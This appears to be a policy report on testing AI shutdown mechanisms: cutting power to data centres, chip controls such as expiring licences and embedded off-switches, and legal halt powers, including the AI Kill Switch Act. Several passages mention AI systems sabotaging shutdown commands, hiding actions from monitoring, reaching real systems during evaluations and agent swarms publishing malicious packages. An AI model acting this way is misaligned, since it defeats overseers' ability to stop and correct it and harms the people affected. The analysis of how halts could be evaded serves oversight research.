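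The *Incident Review* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, describes how data centres keep running when the grid voltage drops. An uninterruptible power supply takes over at once. In many buildings this is a bank of batteries that carries the load until a backup generator starts. Other buildings use a heavy flywheel that keeps turning long enough to start a diesel engine. A utility that cut the power to stop an AI system would set off the same sequence.

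Backup power is one of the white paper's five failure modes, which also include the difficulty of physically locating the agent and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. In an especially long case in the summer of 2025, a fire knocked out a substation in Loudoun County, in the middle of Virginia's main data-centre district. Gottlieb reported in *Data Centers and Outages* that the data centres served by the substation used backup power for several days, citing Virginia's environment department.

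Several days is far too long for an emergency shutdown. Officials could also block fuel deliveries to the generators, but the halt would then take as long as the tanks lasted, when it should take minutes. Some AI sites also depend less on the grid. In *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids*, Malik mentions gas turbines at xAI's Colossus facility in Memphis, Tennessee. Losing the grid may only inconvenience a site that can power itself indefinitely.

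A power test must measure what the chips are doing as well as what the building draws from the grid. On 22 July 2026 the load on the network run by PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic region, fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts (MW) in about a minute because a large number of data centres had switched to their own generators. Somebody who saw only the fall in load might have thought they had shut down. If an inspector checked a halt only by reading grid electricity meters, an operator could pass by switching to diesel generators while its chips kept running.

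Stopping the computers by cutting their power means disconnecting the generators and batteries as well as the grid supply, and usually only the operator's own staff are well placed to do that. This is why Colgan and colleagues call grid disconnection "at best a weak backstop". They consider a court order the realistic route if the companies won't act voluntarily. In a useful live drill, the operator would disconnect one hall from every source of power while outside engineers checked that nothing restarted. A court could learn from this how long compliance takes, but not what would happen if an operator resisted.

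Locating the agent needs a separate test, which can run without switching anything off. Organisers could place a harmless agent in one of several hundred data centres, give investigators only the record of its network traffic, and time how long they take to identify the building. If they take three days, a faster circuit breaker would do little to speed up the shutdown.

The white paper judges current policy proposals insufficient because they concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. This criticism is only partly fair to the *AI Kill Switch Act*. According to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026), the bill would require frontier labs to have a shutdown mechanism, which is a matter of implementation. But the mechanism would belong to the developer, who has no control over the agent in the Brown scenario. To help there,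 the bill would need to place duties on the firm that deploys the agent and on the operator of the building. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, set up an expert panel in September 2026 to study emergency brakes for AI, and the panel could still take up this question.

### Existing powers over large electricity users

Some authorities can already order data centres to use less electricity. In 2025, Texas passed Senate Bill 6, which applies to users of more than 75 MW. According to the Compute Law Blog, these users must accept cuts to their electricity use during grid emergencies, without payment. Texas also has a voluntary scheme that pays large flexible users to cut their consumption when the grid needs it.

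The law shows that a state can require data centres to accept being switched off as a condition of connecting to the grid. It has three weaknesses as an off switch for AI. It can be used only during an electricity shortage, so an official who wanted to stop a dangerous model would need some other authority. It exempts smaller sites, which may be the ones that matter for inference. And a data centre with generators can keep its computers running after it stops drawing power from the grid.

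To assess the Texas power, a tester would first ask whether the grid operator has ever used it on a data centre and, if so, then ask what the chips did during the cut. Records of electricity use can provide evidence about two steps in a halt by showing how quickly the order reached the site and how much the load fell. The data centre operator's job logs would be needed to show what the chips were doing.

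Federal emergency orders in 2026 instead let grid operators push data centres onto their own backup generators to relieve the grid. Spotlight PA (2026) counted six such orders since May, covering PJM and the Southwest Power Pool, which operates from Montana to Louisiana. Grid operators said in July that they had not yet had to use this authority during the summer's heat waves. In October, Combs (2026) reported in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* that another order authorised an electricity distributor to direct large customers to backup power if needed.

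These orders work only if the data centres can keep running without the grid, so a successful order would be further evidence that a power cut does not stop AI. The federal government's best-known emergency power over electricity is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. *The President and the Power Grid*, in the Michigan Law Review, explains that this section lets the Department of Energy order the "temporary" connection of power plants or transmission facilities in a war or emergency. Using it to disconnect a customer would take some legal argument, because its text is about making connections.

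### What happens when many data centres leave the grid at once

If officials stopped many data centres at once, the sudden fall in demand could disturb the grid. Power stations must match consumption from moment to moment, so when a large load disappears, they briefly produce too much. The frequency of the alternating current then rises above its normal level, which in North America is 60 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. The voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines. If either rises too far, it can damage equipment or cause protective systems to disconnect it. Grid engineers have long planned for the sudden loss of a power station but, as NERC notes, not for losing so much demand at once.

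NERC's review covers an evening in July 2024 when about 1,500 MW of data-centre load disconnected from the grid in Virginia. The trigger was the failure of a lightning arrestor, a device that protects a line from surges, on a 230-kilovolt line. Equipment at each end of the line automatically tried to reconnect it three times, as it would after a temporary fault such as a branch touching the wires. This fault was permanent, so the initial failure and the attempts to reconnect caused six sharp dips in voltage within 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second.

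Many of the data centres had a control that counted such dips. A typical setting moved the building to backup power after three dips within a minute and kept it there until somebody reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. At that moment the customers' own equipment, not the utility, disconnected about 1,260 MW from the grid, and the load did not return for hours.

The effects were mild. Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and returned to normal in about four minutes, while voltage in the area rose to at most 7% above its nominal level. Operators lowered the voltage by switching off capacitor banks, which are normally used to raise it. NERC judged that neither change had threatened reliability, but warned that the danger would grow with the number of data centres.

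A drill at one data centre would have missed almost all of this. Bauer (2025) reports in *Data Center Event*, a set of NERC slides, that the lost load was spread over about 60 connection points at 25 to 30 substations, with each point losing between 2 and 85 MW. Disconnecting even the largest would have removed less than 6% of the total. If the effect on frequency is proportional to the load, this would have raised the frequency by about 0.003 Hz, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

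Size is only part of the reason. The line's reconnection sequence and the dip counters each worked as their engineers intended, but the combination caused trouble across dozens of buildings with similar settings. Testers at a single building could have recorded a success after confirming that its counter moved the load to backup power on the third dip. To foresee the event, they would have needed to know how the neighbouring buildings were set up and how the utility's line would behave.

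The same thing happened on a larger scale two years later, in July. Another line failure, in February 2025, had already moved between 1,500 and 1,800 MW to backup power; PJM and Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* give different figures. *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) puts the number of data centres at about 40. In an article that Christie republished in *The Tail Wagging the Dog* in March 2026, PJM's head of operations, Mike Bryson, wondered what would happen if the grid lost 3,000 or 5,000 MW, and the July event was a loss on that scale.

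On 22 July a cable pulled loose from its fitting on another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia, and about 3,800 MW of load moved to backup power, the largest such transfer PJM had seen. According to preliminary findings from the utility, Dominion Energy, this happened in two waves. The first removed 2,970 MW from the grid, which raised the voltage in the area. The high voltage made more data centres disconnect about a minute later, removing another 1,099 MW. The grid's frequency reached 60.092 Hz.

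If officials cut the power to one group of data centres, the resulting rise in voltage could cause a second wave, in which data centres that the order did not cover also drop off the grid. These would probably keep computing on their generators, but the disturbance would be larger than the planners had expected. A drill at one small site would not produce a second wave, because it would barely change the voltage.

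PJM nevertheless brought the balance between supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, when the rules allow thirty, and reported no significant effect on reliability. The customers had returned their load to the grid within half an hour. The operators had no warning, but they could be warned before a planned halt. This evidence gives no strong reason to think that the grid would make a regional halt of about 3,800 MW impossible.

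A wider halt would be harder. Dominion lists maximum loads of 4,248 MW for the Loudoun County cluster and 2,186 MW for the Prince William County cluster. If both peaked together and stopped at once, the grid would lose about 6,400 MW of load, some 70% more than the loss in July 2026. Idle chips draw much less power than busy ones, so if every developer ended its jobs in the same minute, the effect on the grid could resemble a mass disconnection.

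Planners could reduce the shock to the grid by stopping the sites in stages. A fall of 3,800 MW spread evenly over half an hour is about 127 MW a minute, which gives power stations time to adjust their output. The extra half hour would hardly matter in a moratorium but could matter a great deal in an emergency. It might be sensible to stop the dangerous system at once and wind down the remaining sites slowly. Restarts need the same care, and NERC advises utilities to agree with large users on how fast they may reconnect.

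Malik cites an energy executive who compared the demand of a one-gigawatt (1,000 MW) data centre to Boston's, except that half of the data centre's demand can appear or disappear within seconds. Switching off a single site of that size would noticeably affect the grid, so the organisers of such a drill would need to involve the grid operator. Smaller drills are still useful for finding faults in the building itself. In July 2026, for example, one data centre fed current back into the broken line, a fault that engineers would much rather find during a drill at a quiet time.

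Simulating the effects of many sites stopping together is safer than a live test, but it requires accurate data on how each data centre responds to disturbances. NERC has urged grid planners to require models of these responses from large users and to study how much load the grid could lose at once. In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the US energy regulator, ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards for computing loads by the end of the year. PJM and Wharton expect these to cover modelling data on when data centres disconnect and how they recover. Minimum requirements for staying connected through a disturbance should follow in 2027.

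## Testing controls on AI chips

Cutting the power to a data centre stops AI only if officials know where the building is and can get its staff to disconnect the backup supplies. Controls on the chips could in principle avoid both problems, because a chip could be built to stop working unless somebody had recently authorised it.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, combine several such controls into a "Compute Pause Button". It would temporarily stop anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of computation, such as 10²⁵ FLOP, and experts would revise the limit as algorithms improved. The button would need hardware that enforces limits, records that trace the chips, and laws that require companies to take part. Al Ramiah and colleagues write that "credible mechanisms already exist", but in their comparison the most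 tamper-resistant ones need years of research. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms for feasibility and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature.

| Control | What a halt would consist of | What exists in 2026 | What exists only as a design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Nothing by itself; it tells officials which chips to stop | Customs data and companies' own inventories | A global register that follows each chip from factory to scrap |
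| Location check | Disabling chips that cannot prove where they are | Nvidia software that reports locations | Chips that work only in approved regions |
| Expiring licence | Declining to renew | Paid licences that unlock features of some Intel processors | Licences for AI computation |
| Embedded off switch | Declining to renew | Circuit designs | Chips that contain the switch |
| Limit on linking chips | Withdrawing approval for large clusters | Slower cables that a data centre could install | Chips with limits built in |

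### Registers and location checks

A register gives each chip an identity and records who owns it and where it is. Ansari thinks building one would take engineering but no fundamental research, partly because fewer than two dozen factories made the most advanced types of chip in 2023. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that chipmakers report what they produce and sell, and that later owners declare where they keep the chips and what they use them for.

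Testers should check a register in both directions. They could pick 200 entries and ask to see the chips, which would reveal missing ones, and then pick 200 chips in data centres and look them up, which would reveal unregistered ones. They can take the second sample only from buildings they know about, so they would learn little about secret sites even from a perfect score.

A location check can show whether a chip is still where the register puts it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual method. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

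distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km of the server, or within about 1,000 km if the signal travelled through optical fibre, where light is slower. Using several servers can narrow the area. A slow reply may mean that the chip is far away or that the network is busy, so testers should count how often the check raises an alarm about a chip that has not moved. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and cost less than $1 million over several years.

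Nvidia already runs a check of this kind. Customers install a program that estimates a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia builds location-check tech to curb smuggling of restricted AI chips*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the program, now called Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 of Nvidia's data-centre chips. Nvidia has said it will require the program at "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the US. It was still voluntary for most other customers in November 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* noted that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from all of them.

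Nvidia's monitoring software cannot halt chips. If Nvidia saw one of its chips in a forbidden country, the company could not deactivate it, as Jacobs points out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*.

The US Chip Security Act would not change this. In early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the final annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Companies could comply through facility inspections, written attestations or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The version a House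 committee approved in March gave the department a year to write reporting rules and did not require any means of disabling chips remotely, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia's software is better evidence than either statement of whether the requirements can be met, at least for customers who cooperate.

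### Licences that expire

Al Ramiah and colleagues describe "offline licensing", a form of expiring licence in which each chip receives a fixed budget of computation and counts what it uses. When the budget runs out, the chip stops or slows sharply until its owner obtains a new licence. The new licence can arrive on a storage device, so the scheme also works for chips with no internet connection. The licensing authority can halt AI work by declining to renew licences.

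Manufacturers could add such a scheme to existing chips by updating their firmware, the low-level software that runs a device. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that this could be ready within a year, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low. Ansari describes a RAND version in which a chip with an expired licence runs at 1% of its normal performance. Chips limited in this way could still do some work, since a million of them would match 10,000 at full speed.

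Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building the licence check into the chip's circuits. Thousands of small "security blocks" would each control some simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as addition or the routing of data. Each block would go through the same steps:

1. The block generates a random number and sends it to the authority, probably through the chip's owner.
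2. If the authority approves, it uses a secret key to produce a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the licence with a public key wired into its circuit, then increases its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the work and the chip can no longer compute correctly.

The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. Petrie chose this arrangement because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to offline chips in unknown places. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. Petrie calculates that even after about 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new number matches an earlier one is roughly 10⁻²⁵.

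Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100.

Nobody has built a chip like this. Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If the work had started when Ansari wrote in April 2026, these switches would be widespread between late 2031 and spring 2034. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes another design, which seals each chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor that supervises it. This design could enforce more detailed rules, such as a limit on the total computation used to produce a model, but it also needs years of development.

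How quickly a shutdown takes effect depends on how long the licences last. If they last seven days, renewals are spread evenly over the week, and the authority stops renewing today, half the chips stop within three and a half days and the last one stops after seven. A training run on 1,000 of those chips could stall much sooner, because each chip depends on results from the others. On average, the first of the 1,000 licences would expire after about ten minutes. Inference capacity would fall more slowly, since the remaining machines could keep serving users. In Petrie's design, which limits licences by operations instead of days, lightly used chips would take longest to stop.

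Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that owners have time to repair a broken connection to the licensing authority. That would suit a moratorium but would be too slow for an emergency shutdown. Hourly licences would stop the chips within an hour, but any fault that closed the authority for an hour would also stop them. Shorter licences therefore make halts faster but accidental halts more likely, and a test should measure both how long a halt takes and how often chips stop by accident.

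### Limiting clusters and slowing chips

Limits on linking chips work differently because they are meant to be in force all the time. Under one proposal Ansari discusses, chips could exchange data at full speed only within an approved group and at less than one gigabyte per second outside it. A regulator could stop large training runs by withdrawing approval from the larger groups. Small groups could still run finished models, so this would halt some training but not inference.

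Data centres could install slower cables within a year, according to an estimate that Al Ramiah and colleagues cite, but chips with built-in limits would take longer. The two papers agree that improvements in training methods are weakening this control. Al Ramiah and colleagues point to research at Google DeepMind in which large-scale training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips. Testers would therefore need to measure how much the limit slows the best current training method, not just the speed of the cables, and repeat the test when a better method appears.

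A control could also slow a chip without stopping it. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) propose circuits that restrict a chip's fast on-chip memory on command. They tested the idea on a simulated Nvidia A100 and cut performance by up to 80%, enough to make a task take five times as long. The simulated chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, which is well under a thousandth of a second on a modern chip.

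Their results also show that a narrow test could easily mislead. A language model first reads a prompt and then writes its answer piece by piece. Cutting the memory's capacity to an eighth slowed the reading stage by up to 80% but hardly affected the writing stage. Making the same memory respond more slowly slowed the writing stage but hardly affected the reading stage. Officials who tried only one of these settings and watched only one stage could wrongly conclude that the control worked on everything or on nothing. The simulated workloads were all inference, so the results don't show how well the method would slow training.

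### What each test can show

The cheapest test of a hardware control is a bench test, in which engineers let the licences on a sample of chips expire and check whether the chips stop. If they pick 300 chips at random from the whole fleet and all 300 stop, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the fleet is faulty, because if 1% were faulty, the chance of picking no faulty chip would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In a fleet of a million, however, 1% is 10,000 chips, the scale at which Petrie wants the design to prevent unauthorised use. To be equally confident that fewer than 1,000 chips are faulty, the engineers would need to test about 3,000 without a failure.

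This calculation assumes that the engineers chose the sample themselves. If the manufacturer supplied the chips, or took them all from one production batch, the result could be weak evidence about other chips. A bench test also does not show what happens when an owner wants the chip to keep running.

That requires an adversarial test, in which independent specialists try to make the chip work without permission. If they succeed, the designers learn of a weakness they may be able to fix, but a failed attempt shows only that people with that much skill, time and money could not do it. The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project with about $1 billion to spend, so a failed three-month attempt by ten specialists would be weak evidence that the chip could withstand it. A pass can also go out of date as new vulnerabilities are found. Ansari notes that researchers repeatedly found them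 in SGX, a protected area inside Intel processors.

Ansari argues that controls do not have to be tamper-proof if tampering leaves evidence, which is roughly how nuclear inspectors protect their seals and cameras. It is easier to test whether tampering leaves evidence than whether it is impossible. Organisers could mix altered chips with untouched ones and count how many altered chips inspectors identify and how many untouched ones they wrongly report. The result would matter most for a moratorium, where inspectors have time to react. In an emergency, finding a broken seal a month later would be little help.

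A trial on one cluster can reveal problems that do not appear when chips are tested singly. The authority would withhold licence renewals from perhaps 2,000 working chips while outside engineers recorded when each chip and each job stopped. The engineers might find that some machines had never been part of the licensing scheme, or that withholding the renewals also stopped chips in another building. The authority should then restore the licences to see whether everything restarts. Since the company would have volunteered, the trial would not show whether officials would withhold renewals from a company that objected.

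The widest test would withhold renewals from every licensed chip at once. Nobody can run it yet because no such fleet exists, and if one did, its owners would probably object strongly. Owners might accept a milder version in which a missed renewal slowed every chip by 10% for an hour. Any chip that stayed at full speed would be one the refusal had not reached. This test would not show that the chips stop completely, but a bench test could. If an outage ever stopped renewals by accident, it would be worth recording, before service returned, which chips had not responded.

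One incidental advantage of licences is that they can expire at different times, which would spare the electricity grid a sudden fall in load.

### The chips that have no control

These tests cover only chips that contain the control, so a halt could fail even if every one of those chips stopped on command. If chips with the control make up 30% of the world's AI computing power, the other 70% can keep running. Testers should measure this share by computing power rather than by number of chips, since one new chip can do the work of several old ones.

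The share would rise as owners replaced older chips. The controlled share after *t* years is 1 − 0.7 × (1 − *r*)ᵗ if the total stock stays the same size, all new chips contain the control, and owners replace a fraction *r* of the older ones each year. But the stock has been growing fast. Petrie cites an estimate that the computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months, so the last two rows of the table below use that rate and assume that nobody retires an older chip.

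| Assumption | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant stock, 10% of older chips replaced each year | 30% | 37% | 43% | 54% |
| Constant stock, 20% replaced each year | 30% | 44% | 55% | 71% |
| Constant stock, 30% replaced each year | 30% | 51% | 66% | 83% |
| Stock doubles every ten months, all new chips controlled | 30% | 70% | 87% | 97% |
| Stock doubles every ten months, 60% of new computing power controlled | 30% | 47% | 54% | 59% |

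Rapid growth would help only if nearly every manufacturer took part. In the last row, some manufacturers leave the control out, perhaps because their countries reject it, so the controlled share can never exceed 60%.

Even the fourth row is less reassuring than it looks, because the controlled share reaches 97% through growth in the total while all the older chips remain. Those chips could still do any training run they could do at the start, and they could train more capable models as training methods became more efficient. The controlled share is a reasonable measure for a halt that aims to stop the largest projects, but the amount of uncontrolled computing power matters more for a ban on all training above a fixed level of capability.

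The 30% starting point is optimistic, because no AI chips currently have embedded off switches. Until some do, a halt would have to rely on firmware licences, which could be added to older chips but are easier to tamper with, or on people who can shut down the data centres.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, Nvidia argued that a built-in switch would give hackers a single point from which to disable its processors, which are used in hospital scanners, air-traffic systems and self-driving cars as well as AI data centres. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device that gave the US government access through stored keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and Nvidia says the chip's existence undermined trust in security. Nvidia calls a hardwired switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control", but accepts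 software that customers choose to install.

Congress was not then close to requiring such a switch. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reported that the bill under discussion would have required only location checks. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since Business Standard reported that China's cybersecurity regulator had questioned the company about possible backdoors. But the regulator's suspicion supports Nvidia's claim that buyers would distrust a chip that a foreign government could stop.

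The designers have answers to several of these points. Petrie's switch would go into AI accelerators, so a hospital scanner with a different kind of chip would not need one. The check would use a public key, which leaves no secret on the chip to steal. The system could also require several independent parties to agree before anyone used the authority's signing keys. Owners would know about the licence, so it would not be a secret backdoor, but it could still be hijacked or abused for political ends. Ma and Forzani share Nvidia's worry that a full-chip shutdown creates a single point of failure, which is one reason they prefer to slow a chip by degrees.

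Nvidia's point about permanence is harder to answer, because manufacturers can correct faulty software with an update but cannot rewire a chip they have already sold. Petrie concedes that flaws in the blocks could stop legitimate work, and expects chip designers to prevent those flaws with the methods they use for other circuits.

Using thousands of blocks makes the switch harder to bypass, but it also gives the chip more ways to stop by mistake. Suppose each block has a one-in-a-million chance per year of wrongly stopping its part of the chip, and the blocks fail independently. With 10,000 blocks per chip, about 1% of chips would stop by mistake each year, or 100 in a cluster of 10,000 chips. The actual rate is unknown because the blocks do not exist. Once they do, engineers could run 1,000 fully licensed chips for a year and count the false stops, which should number about ten if the rate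 is 1%.

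## Testing whether a halt order would be lawful and obeyed

Any method of stopping AI against a company's wishes requires someone with the right to use it. An expiring chip licence, for example, can halt AI only if someone has the right to withhold the licence. Whether a company would obey is a separate question. A company may obey an order that a court would have struck down, or ignore a lawful one because the fine is less than the revenue it would lose.

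### Who could order a halt today

*Would it even be constitutional to pause AI*, an analysis from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, found no clear provision in the president's emergency powers that would support a pause. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, has no clear provision for stopping an AI system that an American company built in the United States. The institute concluded that Congress would probably have to pass a law granting that power.

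AEI also points to the Berman Amendments, which bar the president from using economic emergency powers to restrict the flow of "informational materials" across borders. In 2020, federal judges in *TikTok v. Trump* and *Marland v. Trump* blocked restrictions on the Chinese-owned video app TikTok, partly because of these amendments. An AI developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are informational materials too.

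Export controls give the government a stronger legal basis, and it issued an order under them in June 2026. They govern transfers to foreign countries and foreign nationals, so they do not directly prohibit a company from training a model in the United States or running it for Americans. But an order covering foreign users can still stop a whole service if the company cannot quickly tell them apart from other users.

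Courts can also order a company to stop an activity when somebody sues it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters. Such lawsuits usually come after the harm, but a judge can grant a temporary order within days or even hours if the evidence is strong.

The European Union has a more direct power under Article 93 of its AI Act, which lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. Article 93 has applied to these providers since 2 August 2026, as Goryachev notes in a blog post. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

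*Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, a technology executive's opinion article in TechRadar, cites Article 55 of the same law as evidence that Europe chose continuous testing and monitoring over a "red button". That is a fair description of Article 55, which lists what providers must do themselves, but Article 93 comes much closer to a red button because it lets the Commission request that a provider withdraw a model from the market. The process is slow, because the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests anything. It also acts only on the model's availability in Europe, so a company could comply fully by withdrawing its model there and still train the next one in Texas.

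The Commission can act only on dangers it knows about. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), describes two incidents in 2026 that suggest the Commission may not hear of them. Researchers attributed more than 2,000 malicious packages on RubyGems, a public software library, to a swarm of OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI did not report this. OpenAI also has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the law requires companies to report may be part of the reason.

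The British government rejected a "kill switch" amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill proposed by Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer. According to TechRadar, it replied that Britain cannot simply turn AI off and that blocking models at home would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere. This is a good objection to a national moratorium, where the risk of activity moving abroad matters most, but a poor one to an emergency power over an agent running in a British data centre.

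UK ministers may already have the power to order a halt. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, they can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, and those regulations can prohibit specified activities. The regulations lapse after at most 30 days, though ministers can make new ones, and any offence they create can carry at most three months in prison. A tester could ask government lawyers to draft regulations that would halt one AI model and to say whether they think the Act allows them.

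China's published rules divide in a similar way. Its Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities restrict network communications in a particular area during a major public-security incident, with the approval of the State Council, the country's cabinet. As with any network cut, training could continue inside the building. China's 2023 measures on generative AI let regulators suspend a service if the provider commits a serious violation or refuses to correct one. But the measures cover only services offered to the public in China, so they don't apply to a model that a laboratory keeps for its own research. Beijing could probably do more than the statutes provide for, since the state has many informal ways to make a company comply. The US government may be able to do less than its statutes suggest, because court challenges to a power that looks adequate on paper can last months.

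### The AI Kill Switch Act

The Kill Switch bill, H.R. 9917, dates from 23 July 2026, according to US House of Representatives records. The text that Lieu released covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at cloud prices. It applies only if the company operates the system, offers it to others and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

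Read literally, the revenue test leaves out new models. If a company released its most capable model in March, the model would have earned nothing the year before, so the company might not need a way to shut it down until the following January. A model that the company uses only internally might never qualify. The bill would have the Department of Homeland Security revise both definitions every year, so the secretary could close this gap.

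Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use;
- shut the system down.

The list does not mention training. "Shut down" might include it, but the bill does not define the phrase, and a company could plausibly say it had shut down a model while continuing to train the model's successor. The secretary would have to consider requiring milder steps, including moving services that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version.

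The secretary could give an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, a system hiding its actions from monitoring, and a "loss-of-control scenario" in which a system pursues a goal nobody intended. The sponsors' press release, Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower because it requires that an incident has already occurred, so an official with strong evidence that a previously well-behaved model was about to cause catastrophic harm would have no incident to cite.

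A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It could ask the secretary within 48 hours to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill does not settle whether that court could suspend the order while it considered the case, and this could affect how long a real halt lasted.

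#### What disobedience would cost

The government could fine a company up to $2 million a day for lacking a required ability and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order. The larger fine would be ruinous for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, since it earns about $1.4 million a day from its system. But a company that earns $40 billion a year takes in about $110 million a day, more than five times the fine. It might keep the system running and pay, especially as the government could impose the fine only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Another clause is a more serious threat to a rich company because it lets the attorney general ask a federal court to intervene, and ignoring a judge can bring escalating penalties for contempt.

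The bill also excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. Engineers who found during a drill that their shutdown command failed could therefore repair it without exposing the company to a fine. But the 30 days begin at discovery, so the deadline doesn't start for a company that never tests its command. A company whose shutdown failed in a real emergency might also claim this protection if it fixed the fault three weeks later.

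#### Whether anyone must test the ability

The bill would not expressly require anyone to test the shutdown ability before an emergency. Companies would have to "maintain" it, and the government would have to check compliance by audit, inspection or other review, but only after a company confirms that it has carried out an order. The secretary would publish voluntary shutdown standards, which could recommend drills. The secretary could probably also subpoena the results of any drill a company had run. Outsiders would be unlikely to see those results, because under the bill freedom-of-information laws would not apply to non-public information that companies submit.

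Voluntary federal guidance is more demanding. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes ten practices that three US agencies published in October 2026 for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable AI agents. The practices include writing shutdown policies for unintended activity and monitoring failures, and checking that shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents after an incident. An operator that followed them would test its off switch at least once, but perhaps only after an incident had already required its use.

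H.R. 9917 mainly deals with drills by excluding anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" from its covered incidents. Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws. If engineers ordered a model to stop during a drill and it disabled the stop command, that would be about the strongest warning a drill could produce, but the company would not have to report it and the secretary could not act on it.

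The exclusion makes sense because companies would run fewer tests or choose easier ones if a bad result could bring a shutdown order. A better draft might keep the exclusion for orders but drop it for reports, so that officials would learn of a failed drill without gaining the power to punish it.

The scope of the exclusion is also unclear, and several of the most alarming incidents of 2026 began as tests. Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had reached real systems during cybersecurity evaluations because somebody had left a supposedly isolated environment connected to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation. A company could argue that everything they did was part of a structured test. The government could reply that an environment open to the internet is not a controlled one, but the bill requires a controlled environment only in its definition of red-teaming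 and does not define "other structured testing".

By early October the bill had at least eleven cosponsors, including two Republicans, and the tracking site PolicyRisk showed no roll-call votes on it. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### Other proposals in Congress and California

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried on 16 September 2026 to get the AI Emergency Button Act through the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it. The bill would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch, and the company, not the government, would decide when to use it (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026).

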